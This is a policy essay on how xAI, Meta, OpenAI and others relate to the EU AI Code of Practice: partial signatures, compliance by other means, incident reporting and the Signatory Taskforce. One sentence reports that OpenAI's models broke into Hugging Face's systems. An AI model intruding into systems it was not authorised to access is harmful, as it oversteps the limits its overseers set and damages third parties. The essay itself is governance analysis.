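xAI's published safety framework has moved closer to the code. Its first version after the signature was a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025. In December xAI (2025) published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in which xAI stated that it complied with California's SB 53 and discussed two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

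The current version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, takes its list of risks from the code. It covers four areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

Footnotes credit the Safety and Security chapter for the terminology and early analysis behind this list. xAI promises a full systemic risk assessment at least once a year, and smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident or the release of an updated model.

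Some passages of xAI's framework follow the code's measures closely. Measure 2.1 describes a structured process for identifying systemic risks that starts with listing possible risks and analysing their characteristics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). xAI's process starts the same way. Under Measure 4.2, signatories base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). xAI's framework applies the same condition to all three decisions.

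The published text gives less detail on who is responsible for these decisions. Commitment 8 requires signatories to describe in their framework how they divide responsibility for systemic risk. xAI mentions "risk owners" in its section on incidents, but its governance section has only two sentences and names no committee, post or department. The framework also refers to risk tiers without defining them, and doesn't mention independent outside evaluators, although the code generally calls for them to test models with systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't confirm from the public document that xAI has kept its commitments, but these gaps don't prove that it has broken them, because it may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

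xAI may have brought its framework closer to the code because of the threat of fines rather than because it had signed. It issued the June version five weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine it for breaching Article 55, which would have applied to xAI even if it had not signed. Still, a company that had rejected the chapter would have had less reason to follow its structure and cite it in footnotes.

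xAI was slow to publish the training data summary that Article 53 requires. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that xAI, OpenAI and Google had all failed to publish one. OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code, so xAI's partial signature can't explain the omission. Maynard, a writer who keeps a dataset of these disclosures, pointed out that some older models also have until August 2027 to comply. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported that 20 models appeared to lack a summary that was already due.

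xAI has since published its first summary, for its Grok 4.5 model. It reports using all six categories of data source in the Commission's template and places the model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The size bands are so wide that they often group very different models together. The summary meets a separate duty and does not show that xAI has an adequate copyright policy or complete technical documentation.

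The public record contains no fine or formal proceedings against xAI under the AI Act. The company may have received one of the copyright requests the Commission sent in August 2026, but Euractiv could not learn who received them. Neither xAI nor the Commission has disclosed how the company demonstrates compliance with the duties in the two chapters it rejected.

The Commission's investigation into Grok concerns users of Musk's social network X who had the chatbot produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, as Vergnolle (2026) explains in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, so its outcome will not settle whether xAI has complied with the AI Act's rules for model providers.

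xAI had not changed its choice of chapters by September 2026, when the European Commission still listed it separately from the other signatories.

### What each combination covers

The table shows the combinations a provider might realistically choose. Its entries apply if the Commission continues to accept signatures by chapter and the provider does what the signed chapters require.

| Provider's models | Chapters signed | Duties the code helps to prove | Duties to prove by other means |
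|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | All three | Documentation, information for product makers, copyright policy, all of Article 55 | None that the code covers |
| With systemic risk | Safety and Security (xAI's choice) | All of Article 55 | Documentation, information for product makers, copyright policy |
| With systemic risk | Safety and Security, Transparency | All of Article 55, documentation, information for product makers | Copyright policy |
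| With systemic risk | Safety and Security, Copyright | All of Article 55, copyright policy | Documentation, information for product makers |
| With systemic risk | Transparency, Copyright | Documentation, information for product makers, copyright policy | All of Article 55 |
| Without systemic risk | Transparency, Copyright | Documentation, information for product makers, copyright policy | None that the code covers |
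| Without systemic risk | Transparency | Documentation, information for product makers | Copyright policy |
| Without systemic risk | Copyright | Copyright policy | Documentation, information for product makers |
| Without systemic risk, exempt as open source | Copyright | Copyright policy | None that the code covers |

The training summary and the procedural duties lie outside the code, so no combination of chapters helps with them.

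An open-source developer in the last row is exempt from the documentation duties, so it doesn't need the Transparency chapter to show compliance with them. Signing the Copyright chapter alone therefore gives it as much legal help as a closed developer without systemic risk gets from signing both.

A provider of a model with systemic risk is most exposed if it signs only the Transparency and Copyright chapters, because it has to defend its own approach to everything in Article 55. A company could end up in this position by accident if it signed those two chapters when its largest model was trained with 10²⁴ operations, and then trained a new one with 2 × 10²⁵. Article 56(7) would no longer excuse it from the safety chapter for the new model. It could add the chapter at any time, since the Commission has set no deadline for signing, but it would need to have the chapter's measures ready by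 the time it relied on them.

A partial signature also makes the Commission's enforcement promises less useful to a company. xAI can use the chapter it signed to predict many of the questions officials will ask about risk, but it has no similar guide for copyright. Officials are still likely to ask about copyright because, as Mätzler reported, the AI Office expects companies to cover all three chapters one way or another.

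The effect on fines is less clear. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under codes into account when it sets a fine, and does not limit this to commitments about the duty the company breached. xAI could therefore cite its safety commitments in a case about its copyright policy. They would probably do little to reduce the fine, because careful testing for cyberattack risks doesn't make a failure to respect authors' reservations of rights any less serious.

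### Where the chapters overlap

The legal duties are separate but require some of the same work. A developer needs to know what data went into a model for at least four purposes: the technical documentation, the public training summary, the copyright policy and the assessment of systemic risk. xAI lists reviews of training data among its sources for analysing risk. While examining a dataset for instructions on making weapons, a team can also record where the material came from and whether its owner had refused permission to mine it.

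A company that signs only the safety chapter still has to keep its figure for total training computation up to date, because that figure goes into both the technical documentation and the notification of a model with systemic risk.

Signing the Transparency chapter adds little work for a company that already prepares a detailed Model Report. By contrast, the Copyright chapter affects how a company collects data as well as how it keeps records. A developer may reject it to keep using a web-scraping method that the chapter would restrict, although EU copyright law may restrict that method anyway.

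A company that prepares the documents separately may contradict itself. For example, its Model Report might describe training on conversations with users, while the documentation in its own format omits those conversations. The AI Office could hold both and ask which is right. A mistake in a reply to a formal request could lead to a fine, so a partial signatory has good reason to keep one set of records for all its duties.

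The chapters also depend on each other after a model is released. xAI expects to hear of some serious incidents from companies that adapt its models or build products on them. Those companies can recognise a dangerous malfunction more easily if they know the model's capabilities and limits, which are covered in the documentation they receive under Article 53. Poor documentation could therefore weaken the incident reporting that the safety chapter requires, even at a company that had signed only that chapter.

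### How companies pick commitments under the disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation offers companies much more choice. It began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement for online platforms, advertisers and other organisations, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. Its 44 commitments are divided into 128 measures, and platforms choose which measures to sign up to. A company with several services can make a different selection for each.

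Twitter left altogether in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). The other large platforms stayed, but several reduced their commitments as the code was about to gain legal force. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code's integration into the Digital Services Act on 13 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. From 1 July, independent auditors could check whether the largest platforms kept the commitments they had chosen.

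Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counted the measures to which eleven services had subscribed in 2022 and in January 2025. The organisation campaigns for democracy and had signed the code itself, so it had an interest in seeing the code succeed, but its figures come from documents that the platforms submitted. Adding up its counts for each company's services gives these totals:

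| Company | Services counted | Subscriptions in 2022 | Subscriptions in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 11 | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The overall fall of 31% understates the loss, because many measures concern running the code itself, through monitoring, a shared transparency website and a permanent taskforce. The average service subscribed to 32.3 of these administrative measures in 2022 and 28.0 in 2025. Its subscriptions to other measures, on matters such as fact-checking, political advertising and access for researchers, fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. By 2025, more than half of its subscriptions were to administrative measures.

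The platforms gave reasons for some of these cuts. Microsoft's LinkedIn argued that the fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, but Democracy Reporting International pointed out that LinkedIn's own risk assessment had rated election misinformation and related risks as "high". Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they didn't allow such advertising, although a platform with a ban still has to decide which advertisements are political. TikTok promised to keep some fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same, so another company's withdrawal could release TikTok from them.

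It is uncertain how much legal benefit these partial commitments bring. The website of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation describes the code as a benchmark for very large platforms that "fully adhere and comply with it". That could mean platforms that accept every relevant commitment or platforms that keep all the commitments they chose. The Commission has been clearer about the AI code, under which a company loses the benefit only for the chapters it does not sign.

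The reputational benefit is easier to keep. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents fact-checking organisations, complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that platforms were abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories. Its members have a direct interest, since platforms pay some of them for fact-checking, but the subscription documents support its claim that platforms were abandoning commitments.

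### Whether the Commission should accept partial signatures

The case for accepting partial signatures is strongest when a company would otherwise not sign at all. xAI's criticism of the rest of the code suggests that it would have refused to sign, as Meta did, if it had been required to accept every chapter. The Commission would then have had no commitment from xAI to send it a safety framework and Model Reports on one of the best-known families of advanced models.

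xAI also didn't choose the easiest part, since the safety section held most of the commitments in the third draft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices", and expected it to improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Companies may of course find a chapter cheap because they already do much of what it requires, but xAI's thin section on governance suggests that it still had work to do.

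The main argument against partial signatures is that companies will leave out the chapters they find most burdensome. The people those chapters would have protected may gain nothing from the rest. xAI's promise to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks doesn't help a novelist who wants to keep a book out of training data. Partial signing also weakens the companies' shared interest in a common standard. A developer that accepts the Copyright chapter may have to give up data that a competitor continues to collect, and might reasonably ask to drop the chapter too.

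The disinformation code shows that companies can drop commitments they don't want, but the AI code makes this harder. A company can reject a whole chapter but can't remove the expensive measures from inside one, so xAI could not accept the four categories of risk and reject Commitment 8. Rejecting a chapter is also more visible. The Commission lists xAI separately and states which duties it must show it meets by other means, while finding out what a platform dropped from the disinformation code requires searching through long subscription documents.

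So far, no other large developer has followed xAI. Google, despite its reservations, was still a full signatory in September 2026. One partial signatory in a little over a year is too few to show how companies would behave if the Copyright chapter became much more expensive to follow. For now, the Commission seems to have gained a set of safety commitments by accepting xAI's signature, without losing any copyright commitments from other companies.

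The Commission could lose that advantage if it treated a partial signature as a sign of general good faith. It can avoid this by giving xAI credit only for the safety chapter and examining its copyright policy and documentation as closely as those of a company that has signed nothing. Customers can apply the same rule. A business that worries about copyright claims over Grok's text should ask xAI for its copyright policy, because xAI's place on the Commission's list doesn't show what that policy is.

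## Refusing to sign and proving compliance another way

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign any part of the code. Articles 53 and 55 apply to it just as they do to signatories, but it has to prove its compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means".

### Meta's case against the code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, which had appeared eight days earlier. He wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also predicted that it would throttle the development and deployment of AI models in Europe, according to TipRanks.

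Press reports of the post don't quote any example of a measure that Meta objected to, but comparing the code with the Act suggests some possibilities.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the code sets out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Nothing specific | Four risk responsibilities, with resources and a healthy risk culture |
| Outside evaluation | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators in most cases |
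| Copyright complaints | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | A contact point through which rights holders can complain |
| Serious incidents | A report "without undue delay" | Deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |
| Technical documentation | A list of contents, available on request | A standard form for recording them |

The first three rows support Meta, because the Act does not mention these measures. The claim that they go "far beyond" its scope is more doubtful, because Article 56 expects codes to cover procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, and a company can hardly manage a risk if nobody is responsible for it. A European Commission analysis from October 2026 also traces the measures on responsibility to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

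The objection is weakest for the Transparency chapter. Signatories fill in a form, and the recommended length for an answer is never more than 400 words, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to the code by the law firm Bristows. Signatories don't have to publish the completed form, and national authorities can obtain it only through the AI Office. Meta could have signed this chapter alone, since the Commission accepts signatures by chapter.

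Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty was fair when Meta made it. The Commission published its guidelines on the same day as the refusal and assessed the code as adequate two weeks later. Lawyers still disagreed about what kind of approval the code needed. Some of the text has also remained hard to interpret. The Commission did not publish its analysis of Commitment 8 until October 2026, so a company that signed in 2025 had to interpret that commitment on its own for more than a year.

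But a company that refuses to sign has to rely on the Act, which is vaguer than the code. For example, the code sets a deadline for a developer's first report of a serious incident, while the Act requires reporting without "undue delay". A company that hasn't signed has to decide what that means, and the AI Office may disagree.

According to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, the EU replied that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. This confirmed that Meta was free to refuse, but it did not answer the objection that some measures exceed the Act. A better answer is that the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act, so signing would not have made those measures legally binding, though it would have led officials to check whether Meta was carrying them out.

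### Other objectors and absentees

Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, BNP, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European AI companies asked for a two-year delay, but the Commission declined.

These requests give Meta only limited support. The companies wanted more time before the Act applied, which is different from rejecting the code, and Mistral signed it within weeks. Most of the businesses Kaplan named are also better known for using AI in their products than for training large models. They stand to gain from some of the commitments developers make under the code, such as clear documentation. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, which also helped manufacturers and banks more than model developers.

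In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, which was still a draft. After the code was published, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The administration was partly concerned about who regulates American companies, so a clearer or shorter code might not have satisfied it.

No leading Chinese developer appeared on the European Commission's public list of signatories in September 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were all missing, although the list may be incomplete. Their reasons are unclear, but many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so the open-source exemption may make the Transparency chapter less useful to them.

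### The steps for a company outside the code

A company that does not follow the code first works out which duties apply to each of its models. This takes some care for Meta, for example, because its older Llama models have a later compliance deadline than its newer models, and it publishes the weights of some models but keeps others closed.

In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). An open licence could exempt this model from the documentation duties, but only if it poses no systemic risk. A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of when it would cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations:

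training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion

Meta used about that many for one of its Llama 4 models in 2025, so companies can already reach the threshold. To settle the question, Meta would need its actual training records for both the first run and any later training.

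Once it knows its duties, the company documents how it meets them. For Article 53, it can fill in the code's Model Documentation Form without signing the code, because the form is public. For Article 55, it needs evidence that its safety process works in practice, such as test protocols, results, incident logs and dated records of who approved a release and why.

The company can then do a gap analysis, comparing its measures with the code's. For each measure in the code, it describes its own equivalent practice, cites the evidence and identifies any remaining difference. It can close a gap by changing its practice, or explain why the Act doesn't require that measure.

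In its FAQ, the European Commission says companies that don't adhere to the code "will have to" report their measures to the AI Office, but are only "expected to" explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission offers a gap analysis as one example of how to explain this, whereas Bristows described it as something the provider has to carry out. A company could instead take each duty in the Act and explain how it meets that duty, without mentioning the code.

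After receiving the report, the Commission assesses whether the company's means are adequate. The Act sets no deadline for this assessment, and the FAQ describes no certificate or letter of approval, so a company that hears nothing for six months can't assume that officials are satisfied.

A company that refuses to sign should also plan for further questions from officials, which could be a considerable burden if it releases models as often as Meta. Between April and October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.3, a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, and a larger model called Muse Wonder. Officials could ask about each release, and might want access to run their own evaluations. A company can save time by updating its gap analysis with every release instead of starting again when a request arrives.

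### A gap analysis entry for Measure 8.1

Under Measure 8.1, a company defines and allocates four responsibilities for systemic risk. This measure makes a good example because Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, contains a section on accountability. The entry below is an illustration based on that document. The evidence column lists records Meta might hold, and Meta may have arrangements it hasn't published.

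| Responsibility | Equivalent practice | Evidence to attach | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance | Minutes showing that directors discussed the risks of a particular model | No board committee has a stated role in systemic risk |
| Risk ownership | The Chief AI Officer oversees evaluation and mitigation, and the Director of Alignment and Risk carries them out | A signed release decision, with test results before and after safeguards | One passage lets either official approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval |
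| Risk support and monitoring | The Director assesses risks throughout a model's development | The Director's job description, staff and budget | The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also leads model development |
| Risk assurance | An internal governance team periodically reviews risk management | The team's latest review and the company's response | The framework does not specify how often the team reviews or to whom it reports |

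Meta would have a good case that it has assigned responsibility, since it names two officials and describes their tasks. It would only need to clarify which of them makes the final decision.

The gap in support and monitoring is more serious. The code expects the executive responsible for these not to run research or product development as well, because someone who wants to release a model has a reason to play down its risks. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk may be willing to object to a release, but would have to object to a supervisor.

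Meta could close this gap by letting the Director report concerns directly to the board. Or it could keep its current structure and argue that Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks but doesn't prescribe who reports to whom. It would then need to show that the structure works, and a record of the Director delaying a release over a safety concern would be better evidence than an organisation chart.

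A signatory with the same structure would find it harder to defend, because it would have to explain why it departed from a measure it had promised to follow, as well as show that it met the Act.

The same comparison can also reveal strengths. Meta's framework already requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director sufficient human, financial and computational resources, so the entry for Measure 8.2, on resources, would be short if Meta could produce a budget to support it. Companies outside the code can also use the Commission's checklist for Measure 8.1, which should show them what officials are likely to look for.

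### Whether the code is voluntary in name only

Critics can reasonably object that refusing to sign doesn't free a company from the code, because officials will probably compare its practices with the code anyway. Bristows called the effect of the Commission's warning about extra requests "somewhat ominous" and understood it to mean that refusing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

The Act requires every provider to demonstrate compliance but leaves the method open. Signatories have to produce evidence too. Even if no code existed, Meta would have to explain how it tests its models and why those tests are good enough, and officials would need something to compare its answers with.

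A company that hasn't signed the code can leave out measures that go further than the Act. Suppose it tests its models thoroughly with its own staff and never hires outside evaluators. A signatory that did this would generally have to justify departing from the code, but a company that hasn't signed needs to show only that its tests meet Article 55.

Companies that refuse to sign may have less freedom to rely on their own testers if outside evaluation becomes routine among signatories, because officials could then treat it as part of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. Their best defence would be results, such as evidence that their testers find dangerous capabilities that outside evaluators miss.

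The freedom to prove compliance another way is also worth more to a large company. Meta can pay lawyers and engineers to defend an unusual approach over several years. A start-up with two lawyers may follow the code because it can't afford to do the same.

Critics are right that companies can't avoid comparison with the code, but that doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The July 2026 amendment strengthened the Commission's case by removing its power to give a successful code general validity. The Commission could strengthen its case further by publishing an example of an approach it had accepted that differed from the code.

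### What Meta has published

Meta objected to the code, but not to all safety commitments. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to an earlier version of its framework. Meta announced the framework's current version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

Under the new framework, Meta assigns each model a risk level before adding safeguards. A model is "high" risk if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. Meta may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if even continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release would make one possible in a way that safeguards can't prevent. Meta may continue developing it only if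 it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Meta has applied this process in public. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), it disclosed that the model had reached the high threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It concluded that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk enough for release. A company trying to appear harmless would be unlikely to disclose the first finding, but outsiders depend largely on Meta's own judgement for the second.

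Meta has also brought in outside testers. In *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes how it tested the first Muse Spark on smaller hacking tasks and on multi-stage attacks. This is close to what the code calls for, and Meta could cite it in a gap analysis. But Irregular presented the work as the start of a collaboration, so the AI Office might ask who chose the tests and whether Irregular was free to publish unfavourable results.

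Meta's approach differs more from the code in the risks it covers. Its framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the code also lists radiological and nuclear weapons and the harmful manipulation of people. Under the framework, Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta uses other processes for harms that unfold gradually, so a model that slowly distorted public debate might fall outside the framework. But providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's summary of the Commission's announcement as enforcement began. Meta would need to show the AI Office that its other processes cover these risks.

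Timing is another difference. Signatories' Model Reports are due by the time of release, whereas Meta promises a public report "in a timely manner" in connection with a release. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. The AI Office may have received something earlier.

These publications are useful evidence of compliance with Article 55, but Meta may not have produced them for that purpose, since it would have needed similar documents for California's SB 53 anyway. They also reveal little about Meta's compliance with Article 53, because a risk report can't replace technical documentation or a copyright policy.

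Meta's choice between open and closed weights matters less to its legal position than some press coverage has suggested. In September, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. But in October, Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that publishing Muse Wonder's weights would decide how Meta files the model in Europe. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If so, the model almost certainly poses systemic risk in the Act's sense, and Meta owes the full documentation whether or not it publishes the weights.

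### Meta's later commitments

Meta was still not on the EU's list of signatories in September 2026, and it has not announced a change of mind. It did sign that month's White House plan, which Euronews noted had no legal force.

Meta was slower than its competitors to accept testing by the US government. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on pre-release tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to provide early access. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by late June Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the account to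 the New York Times, which relied on four unnamed people.

Meta seems to have been negotiating rather than refusing outright. The headline of Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, is a quotation, apparently from Meta's side. It is unclear whether the company signed. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not see what participating companies had agreed to.

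This episode makes it harder to attribute Meta's refusal in Europe to the code's wording alone. Meta also hesitated over a voluntary American scheme that would have given officials access to its models, but it readily signed a pledge that no regulator enforces. It may be more reluctant to accept government scrutiny than to make safety promises. However, its reasons for the delay in the United States are not public, and a dispute over security or trade secrets could have caused it.

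The Commission has published no assessment of Meta's alternative means of compliance. Neither the Commission nor Meta has disclosed whether Meta submitted a gap analysis, what it reported to the AI Office or how many requests it has received. Another company considering the same approach therefore still can't tell which alternative measures the Commission would accept, or how much work it would take to defend them. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or formal proceedings against Meta under the rules for model providers, and it had sent its most serious known questions to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

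## Keeping to the code after signing

Signing the code takes one form and one email, but the legal benefit comes from doing what the code sets out. For developers of the most advanced models, that work starts before a model is released and continues for as long as it is in use.

### From the signature to the first incident report

The person who signs must have authority to bind the company, because the commitments affect several departments. Engineers have to record how they trained a model, lawyers have to handle copyright complaints, and directors may have to oversee risk. A head of public policy who signed without consulting these colleagues would commit them to work they had not planned.

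Every signatory to the Transparency chapter documents its models, usually on the Model Documentation Form, and keeps the documentation up to date. The company must keep these records for ten years, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) counts from the model's withdrawal from the market. Someone must therefore maintain them long after the engineers who trained the model have left. Signatories to the Copyright chapter also set up a contact point for complaints from rights holders.

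The Safety and Security chapter adds deadlines for models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a signatory four weeks after notifying the Commission of such a model to confirm its Safety and Security Framework. The framework must also be ready at least two weeks before the model's release. The signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days.

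In the framework, the company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It defines levels of risk, lists the safeguards each level would require, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest level reached so far. It also chooses trigger points, such as an amount of training computation, at which it will run quick tests between full assessments. The company must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model, and it presents the results in the Model Report.

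After release, signatories look for serious incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and product makers a way to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. *Global AI Governance Overview (2025)* lists the contents of these reports, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any action the company recommends to the AI Office. According to the chapter's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

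An invented company that is releasing its first model with systemic risk might have these deadlines:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The company notifies the Commission of the model |
| 31 May 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 7 June 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office access, if the company confirmed the framework on 31 May |
| 1 September 2027 | Release, with the full assessment finished and the Model Report submitted |
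| 1 December 2027 | The company learns of a serious incident |
| 3 to 16 December 2027 | First report due, depending on the harm |
| 1 February 2028 | The company resolves the incident, after sending updates every four weeks |
| 1 April 2028 | Final report due |
| 1 September 2028 | Last day for the first yearly review of the framework |

The incident might bring the yearly review forward, because signatories must reassess their framework sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. In each review, the company records every time it departed from its framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent further lapses. An honest review is good evidence that the company takes the code seriously, but it also leaves a written list of failures that the Commission could demand to see. The recitals' assurance about admissions of wrongdoing covers only incident reports, not these reviews.

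All of this depends on the people who hold the four risk responsibilities in Commitment 8. The law firm BCLP reads the chapter as placing oversight with senior management where appropriate. Small companies may have lighter reporting commitments, since the amended Article 56 requires these to reflect differences in size and capacity.

### OpenAI's account of its practices

OpenAI described its approach in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. The company repeated the practices it had listed when it signed and added a newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices align with the code. It also mentioned its work with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI.

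These practices match many of the headings in the Safety and Security chapter, but the account contains little evidence that OpenAI has carried out any particular measure. OpenAI did not go through the commitments one by one, name the people responsible for risk or disclose how many incidents it had reported. Its Frontier Governance Framework is a better source of detail, but a framework describes a company's plans and can't prove that staff followed them.

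In its account, OpenAI summarised the code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security" and left out copyright, although it had signed that chapter too. It wrote nothing about its web crawlers or how it handles complaints from rights holders. Its main example was giving cybersecurity defenders access to advanced models. OpenAI did not mention that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, a breach it disclosed the same month.

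The AI Office probably has much more detailed documents, and OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of them confidential. A customer that relies on OpenAI following the code should still ask for evidence about the measures that matter to its business, such as the date of the last outside evaluation.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can discuss how to apply the code, including any unclear measures, in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Membership is optional, but most signatories had joined by early February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI Rules*). Members also discuss new research and comment on guidance, and the taskforce can hear from outsiders. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year, but the taskforce had already held four by 17 July.

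The taskforce discussed copyright in March, and safety and copyright in July. The July meeting covered Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Signatories must publish information about the crawlers they use to collect training data and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. They must also disclose any other measures they take to respect copyright holders' reservations of rights. According to a second summary, from the CADE Project, rights holders should also be able to receive automatic notifications when this information changes.

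The safety discussion concerned "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to change its safety approach if competitors release dangerous models. OpenAI had added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. An ordinary release by a competitor would not qualify, but companies still have to work out which circumstances are exceptional.

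The taskforce can't issue binding interpretations, but its discussions may shape the AI Office's guidance. Under the recitals of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with that guidance. The recitals also favour a reading that serves the chapter's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company that relied on a narrow literal reading to avoid a test would have a weak argument, even if the AI Office had not yet published guidance on the point.

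### Companies' influence over their own rules

This arrangement gives companies regular chances to persuade their regulator that a cheaper practice is good enough. Authors and safety researchers have no seats on the taskforce, although it may seek their views.

Several safeguards limit the companies' influence. The AI Office chairs the meetings and has promised to register each one and publish a summary. Companies' comments on guidance don't replace the AI Office's public consultations. But the summaries are brief and leave out commercially confidential matters. CADE's two accounts of the July meeting report what the AI Office presented and don't attribute positions to any company, so an outsider can't tell who asked for what.

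Companies have more direct influence through the criteria they write for themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the code identifies steps at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model refused a dangerous task in testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if it had not refused. This reduces the risk of underestimating the model, but it relies on a judgement that underestimating the model would be worse than overestimating it, and OpenAI did not have to present the choice as a judgement.

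Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the code include a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make such judgements. Companies would remain free to choose but would have to record each choice and their reasons. The chapter already requires them to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, so the proposal would extend an existing duty. Its main advantage is that officials could compare companies' answers and question the outliers, but the office is understaffed and would have more documents to read.

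### What the Commitment 8 report clarifies

Published guidance reduces the need to settle questions in private meetings. The report on Commitment 8 that the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 is an example. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. It then turns the results into priorities for each measure and a checklist for Measure 8.1.

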